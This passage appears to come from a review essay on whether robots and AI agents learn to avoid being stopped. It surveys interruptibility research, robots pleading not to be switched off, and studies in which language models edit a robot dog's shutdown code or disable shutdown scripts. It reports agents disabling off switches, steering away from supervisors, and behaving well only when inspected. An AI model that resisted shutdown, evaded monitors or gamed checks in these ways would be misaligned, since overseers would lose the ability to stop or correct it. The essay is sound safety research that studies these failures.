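Hamilton soon corrected this account, telling the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in simulation or in reality. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* includes both his original account and the correction. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact found no evidence for the original version and could not establish who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023).

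Like Russell's coffee robot, the story therefore illustrates an argument but adds no evidence that machines behave this way. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the attack on the tower illustrates Thornley's worry that training against one tactic may not prevent others.

The drone story also works only if the drone may fire unless someone forbids it, a detail that retellings tend to skip. If the drone needed approval for every strike, it would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link, because no approval could then arrive. The War Zone raised a version of this problem when it asked whether a drone that needed human approval must have been able to rewrite its own rules. A robot with a stop button must similarly be designed either to carry on or to halt when it receives no signal.

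### Positions in which a stop is dangerous

A robot carrying a heavy load up a staircase may be unable to stop without falling or dropping the load. A robot that spent more time in such positions would lower the last factor in the chain without altering the stop circuit.

The robot gains if the danger of stopping it makes a person wait before pressing the button. A nurse who sees the hospital robot halfway up the stairs with an oxygen cylinder has good reason to let it reach the landing first, so the robot gets to continue for those few seconds. If the nurse presses the button anyway and the robot falls, it is usually no better off by its own measure than if it had stopped safely in a corridor, because it makes no more deliveries and may be out of service for longer.

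To use stairs deliberately to avoid being stopped, a robot would have to predict that people hold back when a stop looks dangerous. It could also learn to favour stairs without predicting this, if people had regularly let it finish on them during training. But a delivery robot has ordinary reasons to be on a staircase, so an observer who sees it there learns almost nothing about its motives. A preference for the stairs when a lift is free would be more informative, though a slow lift could also explain it.

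### Fewer stops from good work or from avoidance

A robot can also avoid being stopped by avoiding whatever would make people stop it. This is the hardest method to recognise because it is also what people want the robot to do. A robot that gives pedestrians more room will trip fewer sensors, alarm fewer supervisors and be stopped less often. The same is true of a robot that has learned which corridors the sensors and supervisors do not cover.

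*Human Control* calls a person vigilant if they request shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed would be worse in expectation. A robot that does good work needs to be stopped less often, while one that avoids shutdown needs to be stopped just as often but makes it less likely that anyone will do so.

Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 trips, 50 of which become dangerous enough to call for a stop, and the staff catch 80 percent of those. These figures are invented, and they assume for simplicity that nobody stops the robot needlessly.

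| Robot | Dangerous trips | Share the staff stop | Stops in the log | Dangerous trips nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| More careful | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| More evasive | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

The careful robot and the evasive one each have 20 stops in the log, but the evasive robot makes six times as many dangerous trips that nobody stops. A manager who judged the robots by their stop records would rate them equally. A training process that measured only stops, and penalised the robot for each one, would give both the same penalty.

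The number of stops might also fall for other reasons. *Human Control* notes that people who know more about what an agent will do next can stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests, so better-informed staff may be making fewer needless stops. Staff may also watch a robot less closely after months without trouble, which makes them less likely to decide to press the button in time, even if the robot is only doing its job well.

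To tell whether a robot is careful or evasive, the staff need to count all its dangerous trips, including those nobody stopped. They could review a random sample of recordings, provided the cameras also cover places the robot might choose because nobody is watching. They could also change something that affects the chance of a stop but not the work, such as the position of the button or the supervisor's shift. If the robot then changes its route, it probably isn't doing so to work better.

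A negative result from that experiment is harder to interpret, because a robot that avoids the button out of habit may keep to its old route. Results from real buildings can also be hard to interpret, because stop buttons tend to be where people work. A robot that avoids crowded rooms to save time will also stay away from the buttons, and moving the supervisor may move the crowd.

Researchers who study software agents have an easier task. *SurvAIval* gives each agent a decision about its own future and defines in advance the step the person needs, such as calling a shutdown tool. It also excludes some innocent behaviour that can look like self-preservation, including checking the facts before acting and doing poor work across the whole task. It then compares the conversation with a log of what the agent did. In 43 percent of the cases classed as self-preservation, the agent appeared to comply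 in the conversation, but the log showed that it never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken.

That figure is a reason not to judge an agent by how cooperative it sounds. The method behind it is hard to apply to a robot that nobody has yet asked to do anything. A movement log would show that the hospital robot took the service corridor, but the robot had no required step to skip, so there is no omission that would reveal why it went that way.

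### When the robot asks to stay on

A robot can also try to influence the person directly. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the main experiment on this, in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week's activities with it and then answered its questions about preferences such as pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

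A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participant that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. With about half of the participants, the robot pleaded not to be switched off and said it was scared. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot throughout, so the plea was scripted rather than learned.

When the robot objected, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. If the objection made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The robot's joking had no significant effect on whether people switched it off.

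The plea also slowed down people who did switch the robot off. They waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds when the robot was silent. The delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, among people whose robot had been strictly businesslike until it pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression these people had formed of the robot. Waiting times in that group varied so widely that a few very slow participants may account for much of the average.

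Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter, although an instructor had shown them the button beforehand. They had to hold the button down, which an emergency stop does not require, but the result still shows that a press can often fail when the control is unfamiliar, whatever the robot does.

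These numbers should not be used directly in the chain as the probability that someone decides to press. The task was over, nobody was in danger, and participants were offered the choice to press rather than instructed to. Someone who sees a robot about to crush a patient's foot has a much stronger reason to act. The experiment does show that one or two sentences from a robot can make people weigh the consequences of pressing, which an emergency stop that follows ISO 13850 should not require them to do.

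In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) replaced the offer with an instruction, telling 106 students at the outset to turn the robot off when the task was finished. As each student went to do so, the robot, also a Nao under remote control, asked them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33 percent) left it on. The students took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide.

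This is close to Horstmann's 30 percent, but the second experiment had no silent robot for comparison, so we cannot tell how many students would have left the robot on anyway. The 35 also seem to include students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. This matters less for a stop button, since a person who hesitates and asks for advice has not pressed it.

The students' position relative to the robot made little difference to the result. Of those who supervised it, 29 percent did not turn it off, compared with 34 percent of those who worked with it as equals and 36 percent of those who only talked to it. Őrsi (2024) concludes in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, that a humanoid's unexpected plea could confuse a significant proportion of people in any situation. That conclusion is too broad for evidence from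 two groups of students, one model of robot and a few harmless games. The evidence better supports his practical point about delay, because the average pause ranged from 8.8 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 in the slowest, and even 8.8 seconds is a long time near a machine that can injure someone.

An older experiment suggests that a direct order given at the time may help. In 2007 Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with a robot called iCat, then told them over an intercom to switch it off. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers also said this would erase the robot's memory and personality forever, and the robot begged for its life. People took almost three times as long to switch it off if it had been clever and agreeable during the game, but Őrsi and colleagues report that all of them did it. The robot and the game were also different, so the order may not be why everyone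 complied.

People may respond similarly to a robot with no face or speech. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work, and then asked them to turn it off. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and most of these students said the arm had died. For the other half, the arm first folded itself up slowly, and most said it had gone to sleep.

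The arm had appeared to take an interest in the participants for about two minutes, which probably encouraged this reading. Oberlender and Erel measured what people thought after pressing the button, so their results don't show whether someone who has watched a robot "die" would be slower to press the button next time.

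## Do robots that learn by trial and error learn to avoid being interrupted?

Some do, at least in simulation. Whether a robot learns this depends on the learning algorithm, on whether people interrupt the robot while it is still learning, and on how the training program records an interruption.

A robot can learn to avoid being interrupted without any concept of a button. If it happens to block the way to the button, the run lasts longer and the robot receives more reward, so training reinforces whatever it did in that run.

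### A robot that disables its button

Riedl and Harrison tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated board on which a robot moves one cell at a time. The robot gains 10 points for every step in a blue cell, which stands for doing its job, and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated human walks a fixed circuit and presses a red button on the way past. Until the human leaves the button, the robot is under remote control, which moves it away from the blue cell in a random direction. The robot can also go to the button and disable it. The robot trains for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

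| Case | Score | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses begin only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses occur during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| As above, but each press moves the robot into a simulated world | 9,967 | No |
| As above, with an abrupt return from the simulated world | 9,758 | No |

Each step the robot spends away from the blue cell lowers its score by 11 points, because it misses the 10 points it would have gained there and loses 1. Disabling the button took two extra steps, which lowered the score by 22 points, while the interruptions in the second case lowered it by 4,312. Because the difference was so large, the robot only had to disable the button by chance often enough for training to reinforce that action.

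In the second case, people pressed the button 50 times and the robot never disabled it. It had finished learning before anyone interrupted it, so it had no experience linking the button to a loss. This suggests stopping the learning before the robot starts work among people. That precaution does not help with a robot that has to keep learning on the job, or with one that people had to interrupt for safety during training.

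Riedl and Harrison's own proposal is the simulated world in the last two rows. When someone presses the button, the robot's body stops and goes under remote control, while its learning program starts receiving sensor readings from a virtual copy of its surroundings. The program now controls a virtual body, so it carries on working and earning reward. For the hospital robot, this raises S, the score it expects if someone stops it, to V, the value of carrying on.

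Returning the robot to the real world needs care because its body may be far from its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the robot's program for a while. One drives the body back to work without learning, while the other keeps learning and collecting reward in the simulation. The second copy takes over only when the body reaches a state that gives the highest reward the robot has ever received. In the test, the body spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back, and the learning program registered no loss of reward.

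Without this handover, the robot registered the walk back and lost 209 points. It still did not disable the button in the original layout. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button up one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, the robot disabled the button every time.

A gridworld is easy to copy exactly, as Riedl and Harrison acknowledge, and they have no proof that the method works in general. A hospital robot would need a convincing virtual hospital, with nurses who react to it. If virtual deliveries were easier than real ones, the robot could learn to get itself stopped. It could also learn from being rewarded for the behavior a nurse interrupted. If a nurse stops it just before it rolls over a patient's foot, it may carry on in the virtual hospital, roll over a virtual foot and collect its point for the delivery.

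### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), looked for a learning rule that would make a simulated world unnecessary. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, which is more important and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot comes to prefer staying in.

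This arithmetic treats a trip as a single step, but in Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, going outside is a separate step with a reward of 0. If the robot had to repeat that step for every box, fetching would give a reward of 1 every two steps, and sorting would be better even in dry weather. The example works if the robot can carry at least two boxes each time it goes out, or if each run ends after one box.

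The robot in this story has learned to stay away from the place where people use its off switch, much as the hospital robot took the service corridor, but it has done nothing to the switch itself. Orseau and Armstrong say this happens because the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task, when the designer meant them to be outside it.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts with how the training program records an interruption. When a person's command replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as halting, the program records the replacement as the action the robot took, as if the robot had decided to halt. They call a robot safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions in training, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from a research institute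 to which Armstrong belonged, contrasts this with earlier work on indifference, which dealt with people changing an agent's goals rather than overriding its everyday behaviour.

### Why Q-learning ignores an override and Sarsa does not

Whether a robot is safely interruptible can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return the robot expects if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry a little towards a target, which is the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next situation, s′:

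Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and γ is the discount. Q-learning estimates the value of the next situation from the best action available there, whether or not the robot takes it, while Sarsa uses a′, the action that comes next.

This example uses the version of the warehouse in which each run ends after one box, with no discounting (γ = 1) and α = 0.1. The robot has learned that carrying a box is worth 1 and halting outside is worth 0. It currently estimates the value of going outside at 0.8, and it has just gone out and received a reward of 0.

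- If the weather is dry, the robot carries a box. Both algorithms use the value 1, and the estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82.
- If it rains, the person's override makes the robot halt. Sarsa uses the value of halting, and the estimate drops to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. Q-learning still uses the value of carrying, because that is the best action available outside, and the estimate rises to 0.82 as before.

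Over many runs, Sarsa's estimate for going out settles around 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays in. Q-learning's estimate for going out approaches 1, so the robot keeps going out. Q-learning learns from rainy days that halting outside brings no reward, but this does not lower its estimate for carrying or for going out.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When a person overrides the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the action the robot was made to take. Orseau and Armstrong proved this result and call the variant Safe Sarsa.

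With these algorithms, premise 4 no longer holds. The robot earns less when someone overrides it, but the estimates it acts on leave that loss out. This makes it less efficient, because it goes out for nothing half the time and averages 0.5 when it could have averaged 0.6. It also doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong note that an interruption scheduled for 2 a.m. every night may need a completely different solution, since people would want the robot to leave its work in good order first.

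The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which fits badly with an emergency stop. If people halted it on every trip outside, it would never carry a box and never learn what that is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the robot ignore a share of interruption commands that shrinks towards zero. In one of their schedules, the share at step t is c′/log t, where c′ is a constant no greater than 1. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of commands after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the share, but ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work at all times, so the theorem is better suited to routine corrections than to emergencies.

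It also describes only where learning ends up after unlimited experience. A robot partway through training can still have a bias against being interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, one that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because it expects to lose reward. The proof shows that great learning ability need not lead to resistance, but not that the methods people use to build capable systems have the same property. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about one large family of methods, policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of estimates. Roboticists often use policy search to teach robots to walk.

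### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a reusable test. A robot must cross a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the run ends at 100 steps. A longer route passes over a button that disables the interruption.

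After a million training steps, A2C, a policy-search algorithm that learns from what its current policy does, had learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a more elaborate algorithm based on Q-learning, had not learned to do so after the same number of steps.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded. When the interruption replaced the robot's "left" with "up", Leike and colleagues had to alter their program so that Rainbow learned from "up", the action carried out. If the record had shown "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left in that cell gets it stuck. An engineer who overlooked this could use the recommended kind of algorithm and still lose the protection without warning.

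*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory from interruptions to anything that makes the executed action differ from the one the policy chose, including safety limits and worn motors. The paper distinguishes two incentives that such changes can create. One is to steer towards situations with less interference, by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. A hospital robot might do this by taking the service corridor to avoid staff. The other is for the learner to adjust its actions in its current situation so that they don't trigger the interference. The hospital robot might stay among the staff but drive just below the speed at which they react.

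They then ran four algorithms on a slightly modified off-switch test. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. The evolution strategy tries many variants of a policy and keeps those that score well, without estimating the value of individual actions.

| Algorithm | Steers away from interference? | Adjusts actions to avoid triggering it? | Disabled the off switch? |
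|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper's main text reports 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but its appendix reports 10 million steps and 10 runs. According to the appendix, each algorithm's final policies agreed across all runs. Virtual Sarsa was less steady during training, with individual runs switching between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

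These results show that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its estimates of the future include the override. Researchers had commonly explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by saying that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while the robot follows another. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores interruptions.

A third environment shows the second incentive at work. The agent picks either a simulated task or a real one. In both, it can do the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If it picks the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the real task if the answer is to exploit the flaw. An aborted task scores −3, and an honest real one scores 2. In all 100 runs of each algorithm:

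- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa picked the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and were stopped, for about −3.
- Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw there, for about 1.
- The evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, for about 3.

The evolution strategy had learned to look well behaved when checked, although it had no representation of a supervisor and no goal beyond the score. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the two lowest scorers, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. That preference is reasonable while the supervisor is present, but a robot that ignores overrides keeps trying the actions people block, and it will succeed once nobody blocks them.

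A robot that learns to leave its off switch alone may also disregard damage to itself. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get an agent that both leaves the switch alone and avoids damage, by recording overrides as changed actions and damage as an event in the world.

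### When a stop ends the run

The protection disappears if the training program records a stop as an event in the world. Many training programs do this without anyone intending it, because a stop ends the run. The learning rule then needs a marker, d, which is 1 if the run has just ended and 0 otherwise, and the target in Q-learning becomes

r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, ·)

When d is 1, the target is just the reward r. Suppose a person shuts the warehouse robot down as it steps out into the rain, and the program ends the run there. The target for going outside is now 0 on rainy days and 1 on dry days. The estimate settles at 0.5, so the Q-learning robot stays in, as the Sarsa robot did. Only the record of the shutdown differs from the earlier case, since the algorithm, the rain and the person's behaviour are the same.

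This probably also explains why Riedl and Harrison's robot, which used ordinary Q-learning, learned to disable its button. Remote control moved the robot away from its work. If the program did not record those movements as the robot's own actions, Q-learning would have treated them as part of the environment.

Two obvious fixes do not solve the problem. The first is to switch off learning while the button is down. Riedl and Harrison point out that this doesn't help if the trial is effectively over, because the run still contains less reward. The second is to delete interrupted runs from the training data, but *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that this can introduce another bias. Suppose half of a hospital robot's trips through a crowded ward go smoothly and staff stop the other half just before a collision. If the program deletes the stopped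 trips, only successful ones remain, and the robot learns that the ward is safe.

The theory is also hard to check in small experiments. In *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn, a hobbyist, trained both algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart and ended the run whenever the cart went too far to the right. He had earlier concluded that the interruptions noticeably changed how both behaved. After fixing flaws in the method and collecting ten times as much data, he withdrew that conclusion and wrote that he had more questions than answers. His learners approximated their estimates instead of storing them in a table, as most real robots have to do. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover learners that approximate.

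When several robots learn side by side, one can also learn to prevent another from being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both learn from a reward for speed and a penalty for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to tailgate despite the small penalty. If it then snows, Adam cannot slow down safely.

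Adam's brake works, and nobody has interrupted Bob's car. But Bob's car has learned from the interruptions to Adam's car, through Adam's fear, so giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not prevent the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it can be prevented if the cars can detect interruptions and exclude the affected observations from their learning. The example is a thought experiment, but the situation it describes is ordinary.

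### Training on interventions

In all these cases, the designer wants the robot to learn nothing from being stopped. Many engineers do want the robot to learn from it, because a person stepping in is useful evidence that the robot was doing something wrong.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. A safety driver took over when the car left the lane and could not recover, which ended the run. The reward was the car's forward speed, so its total reward for a run was roughly the distance it covered before the driver intervened, with later distance counted for less. The car learned to follow the lane within a handful of runs.

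The car's learning algorithm could not ignore interruptions, even though it is off-policy and the old rule of thumb was that off-policy algorithms should ignore them. An intervention set the end-of-run marker to 1 and removed all later reward. The method relies on this, because the car learns that leaving the lane is a mistake by losing the later distance.

The reward depends on whether the car moves and whether the driver takes over, but not on why the driver leaves it alone. The car can therefore prevent some takeovers by avoiding manoeuvres it might do badly. Kendall and colleagues noticed that a car trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning right in Britain, where that means crossing oncoming traffic.

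When the driver ended a run for a reason other than bad driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road, an "undo" command restored the model to its state before the run. This prevents the car from learning to avoid interruptions that its driving did not cause. But undoing every run in which the car met other traffic also erases anything it learned about traffic. That loss mattered little on a quiet test road but would matter in a city.

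*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) took the idea further by dropping the task reward. A person watches the robot and can take over with a hand controller. The step before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The return is therefore minus the number of interventions, with later ones discounted. The person only has to notice a wrong action, which is usually easier than showing the robot the right one. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A robot that copied the driver would learn to brake late, while one that avoids interventions can learn to stay out of such situations.

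In simulated tasks, the method did two to three times better on average than the best method that learns by copying corrections. Luo and colleagues also used it on a real robot arm with a human supervisor. The method does not require the robot to be evasive, because when the supervisor notices every mistake, the best way to avoid interventions is to stop making mistakes.

Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly, and their method depends on this. Without discounting, their reward gives the careful hospital robot and the evasive one the same score, −20, because staff stopped each of them 20 times. A robot that can influence whether people notice its mistakes can weaken the link between bad behavior and intervention, and training will reward it for doing so.

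The simulated supervisors in their main experiments could not be fooled in this way. In one version, the supervisor intervenes with a fixed probability, such as 95 percent, whenever the robot's action is worse than the alternative by more than a set margin. This supervisor never gets tired, looks away or stands on the wrong side of a door. The experiments show that a robot can learn a task from an attentive supervisor's interventions, but they give little evidence about what it would learn from a supervisor it could evade.

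Safe interruptibility does not solve the problem here, because a robot cannot ignore interventions and also learn its task from them. A designer could use separate channels for corrections, which count as a penalty, and an emergency stop, whose effects the learner never sees, but the robot would still have to treat the two as different. If people tend to press the emergency stop in the same places where they make corrections, a robot that learns to avoid the corrections will also avoid the emergency stop.

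### Has anyone seen it happen?

Researchers have deliberately trained a real robot to avoid places where it is likely to be stopped. Luo and colleagues describe a navigation robot, built by Kahn and colleagues in 2020, that uses a model to predict where its user will halt it and keeps away from those places. It was designed this way because the places where people halt a robot tend to be bad places for it to go. The robot would treat a kerb and a cautious supervisor's favourite corner the same way if users halted it equally often at both.

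The clearest demonstrations of the more worrying kind of avoidance, in which the robot defeats the supervision and continues the bad behaviour, come from simulation. Riedl and Harrison's robot disabled its button, A2C disabled the interruption in the off-switch test, and the evolution strategy passed an inspection and then exploited the flaw. These gridworlds all included a way to defeat the supervision that was easy to find, so the results show that the learning process can find such a way, but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

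An experiment with Atari games comes closer to showing an agent avoid interruption in a way nobody planned. For the first four and a half hours of training in *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A second program learned from those decisions and took over the blocking. It stopped every catastrophe in two simple games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut their number by a factor of 50. Langlois and Everitt report that the game-playing agent had learned to produce situations that the blocking program misjudged. Nobody had built a disabling button into the game; the weakness was in the blocking program.

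The real car and the robot arm had much less opportunity to avoid being interrupted. The car's policy controlled only steering and speed, with a driver at the wheel. Its rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward 50 steps ahead counted for about half a percent of an immediate one. Staying in the lane was therefore by far the easiest way to keep the driver from taking over. A hospital robot that chooses its own routes and can plan a whole shift ahead could raise the same kind of score by going where nobody is watching.

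## What have today's robots done when someone tries to stop them?

A language model controlling a robot dog has tried to keep the dog running after a person pressed its shutdown button. Researchers have studied this behaviour much more thoroughly in language models without bodies, and they disagree about its cause. Evidence about other kinds of learned control is more limited, because most of those experiments measured something else.

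### The robot dog

Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, reported the experiment in February 2026. The language model's task was to make the robot dog patrol a room. It received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the robot's shutdown code. It resisted in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten real trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the model may have been at least as likely to resist with the real dog as in simulation. After explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown, Palisade Research counted resistance in only 2 of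 100 simulated trials.

The button press had to pass through software that the model could change, and the model had a chance to change it before the shutdown took effect. The experiment therefore reveals little about an independent stop circuit like the one on an industrial arm. It also doesn't show whether the model would have stood in front of the button or kept away from people, because the researchers counted only what it did after the press.

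This is the last factor in the chain of probabilities, the chance that the robot halts once a press gets through. If every attempt to prevent the shutdown worked, that factor was 0.48 in simulation without the instruction and 0.98 with it. With the earlier illustrative values for the two human steps, the chance of a stop in time would rise from 0.447 without the instruction to 0.912 with it, a large improvement from one sentence of text. But a robot that fails to halt after 2 presses in 100 is still far less reliable than the stop circuit of a fixed arm, which fails about 3 times in 100,000 if someone checks it once a year.

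Some working robots also rely on software to stop. The stop command for the Siemens researchers' humanoid ended in a program on the robot's ordinary computer, and a language model with permission to edit that program could do what the dog's model did. Withholding that permission is standard computer security, but it is harder when the model's job is to write robot software. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its model Claude can train a machine-learning model that could control a four-legged robot.

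The experiment is also evidence for premise 3, that a robot can anticipate being stopped. To act as it did, the model had to connect a person's press with a shutdown that had not happened yet, and that shutdown with the code that would cause it. The reinforcement learners in the gridworlds learned to disable their buttons only through repeated trials, without any such understanding.

### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown script

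The robot dog experiment followed a much larger set of experiments on a computer. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a short series of arithmetic problems, fetching them one at a time with a typed command. Partway through, a message warned that the next fetch would start a script that shut the machine down. The model could fetch the problem anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it could interfere with the script and carry on.

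The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given no indication that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The three models responded very differently when an instruction to comply with shutdown was added to the user's request. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2 percent.

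A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's request. Some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The weaker effect of system prompts is a problem for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule about the stop button there rather than rely on each user to repeat it.

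### Do unclear instructions explain the resistance?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) suggests that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal, rather than to preserve itself. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reached this conclusion by examining the reasoning the model wrote out during the task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with a shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

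They also tried two other clarifications on three leading models, Thorstad recounts. One explained that the model could comply by continuing to fetch problems. The other explained that the developers were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. Each clarification eliminated the resistance. The second result is hard to explain by self-preservation, because a model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after learning that it was about to be wiped.

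A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated part of this work in December 2025 with OpenAI's o4-mini. With Schlatter and colleagues' original instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. Schlatter and colleagues had reported resistance in 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs, and the smaller sample could explain the difference. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, the model resisted in none of 100 runs. The project tested only one model and one kind of shutdown. The participant had yet to try, among other things, more pressure to finish the task, higher stakes and a disguised shutdown mechanism.

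These results are good evidence that unclear priorities caused much of the resistance in this task. The problem Russell described with his coffee robot remains, because a model can disable a shutdown script to finish its arithmetic without any wish to survive. The claim that such behaviour is hard to prevent is less well supported, since a clear sentence was enough to prevent it in most of the models.

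It is still strange for a stop button to depend on a sentence in the robot's instructions. A nurse who hits the button cannot first check how the hospital robot's developer worded its priorities, or whether a later instruction to finish the round no matter what has made them unclear.

Making models more ready to stop can also go too far. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that an outsider could halt simulated household robots with short spoken alarms such as "stop immediately". They also found that every prompt that reduced this problem made the robots less responsive to real hazards.

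### How far the results carry

Thorstad accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. But he argues that the arithmetic experiments give little support to the further claim that models will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He points out that nothing in the task would cause significant harm, that the evidence comes from one study of one task, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions removed the effect in other models.

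The models had no indication that anyone would be hurt if they carried on, whereas a person lunging for a robot's red button usually signals danger. A model that respected such signals might stop at once in an emergency, even if it had disabled a script to finish some sums. But the models also had very little at stake. If unfinished arithmetic is enough to make a model interfere with its shutdown, an unfinished delivery round may be enough too.

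Thorstad's point about Grok 4 fits the runs where the instruction was in the user's request, since Grok 4's rate of 72 percent was far higher than the other two models' rates. It fits less well when the instruction was in the system prompt. In those runs o4-mini resisted almost a quarter of the time, and someone else later reproduced the behaviour. The robot dog test has since added a second setting, although the same organisation ran it.

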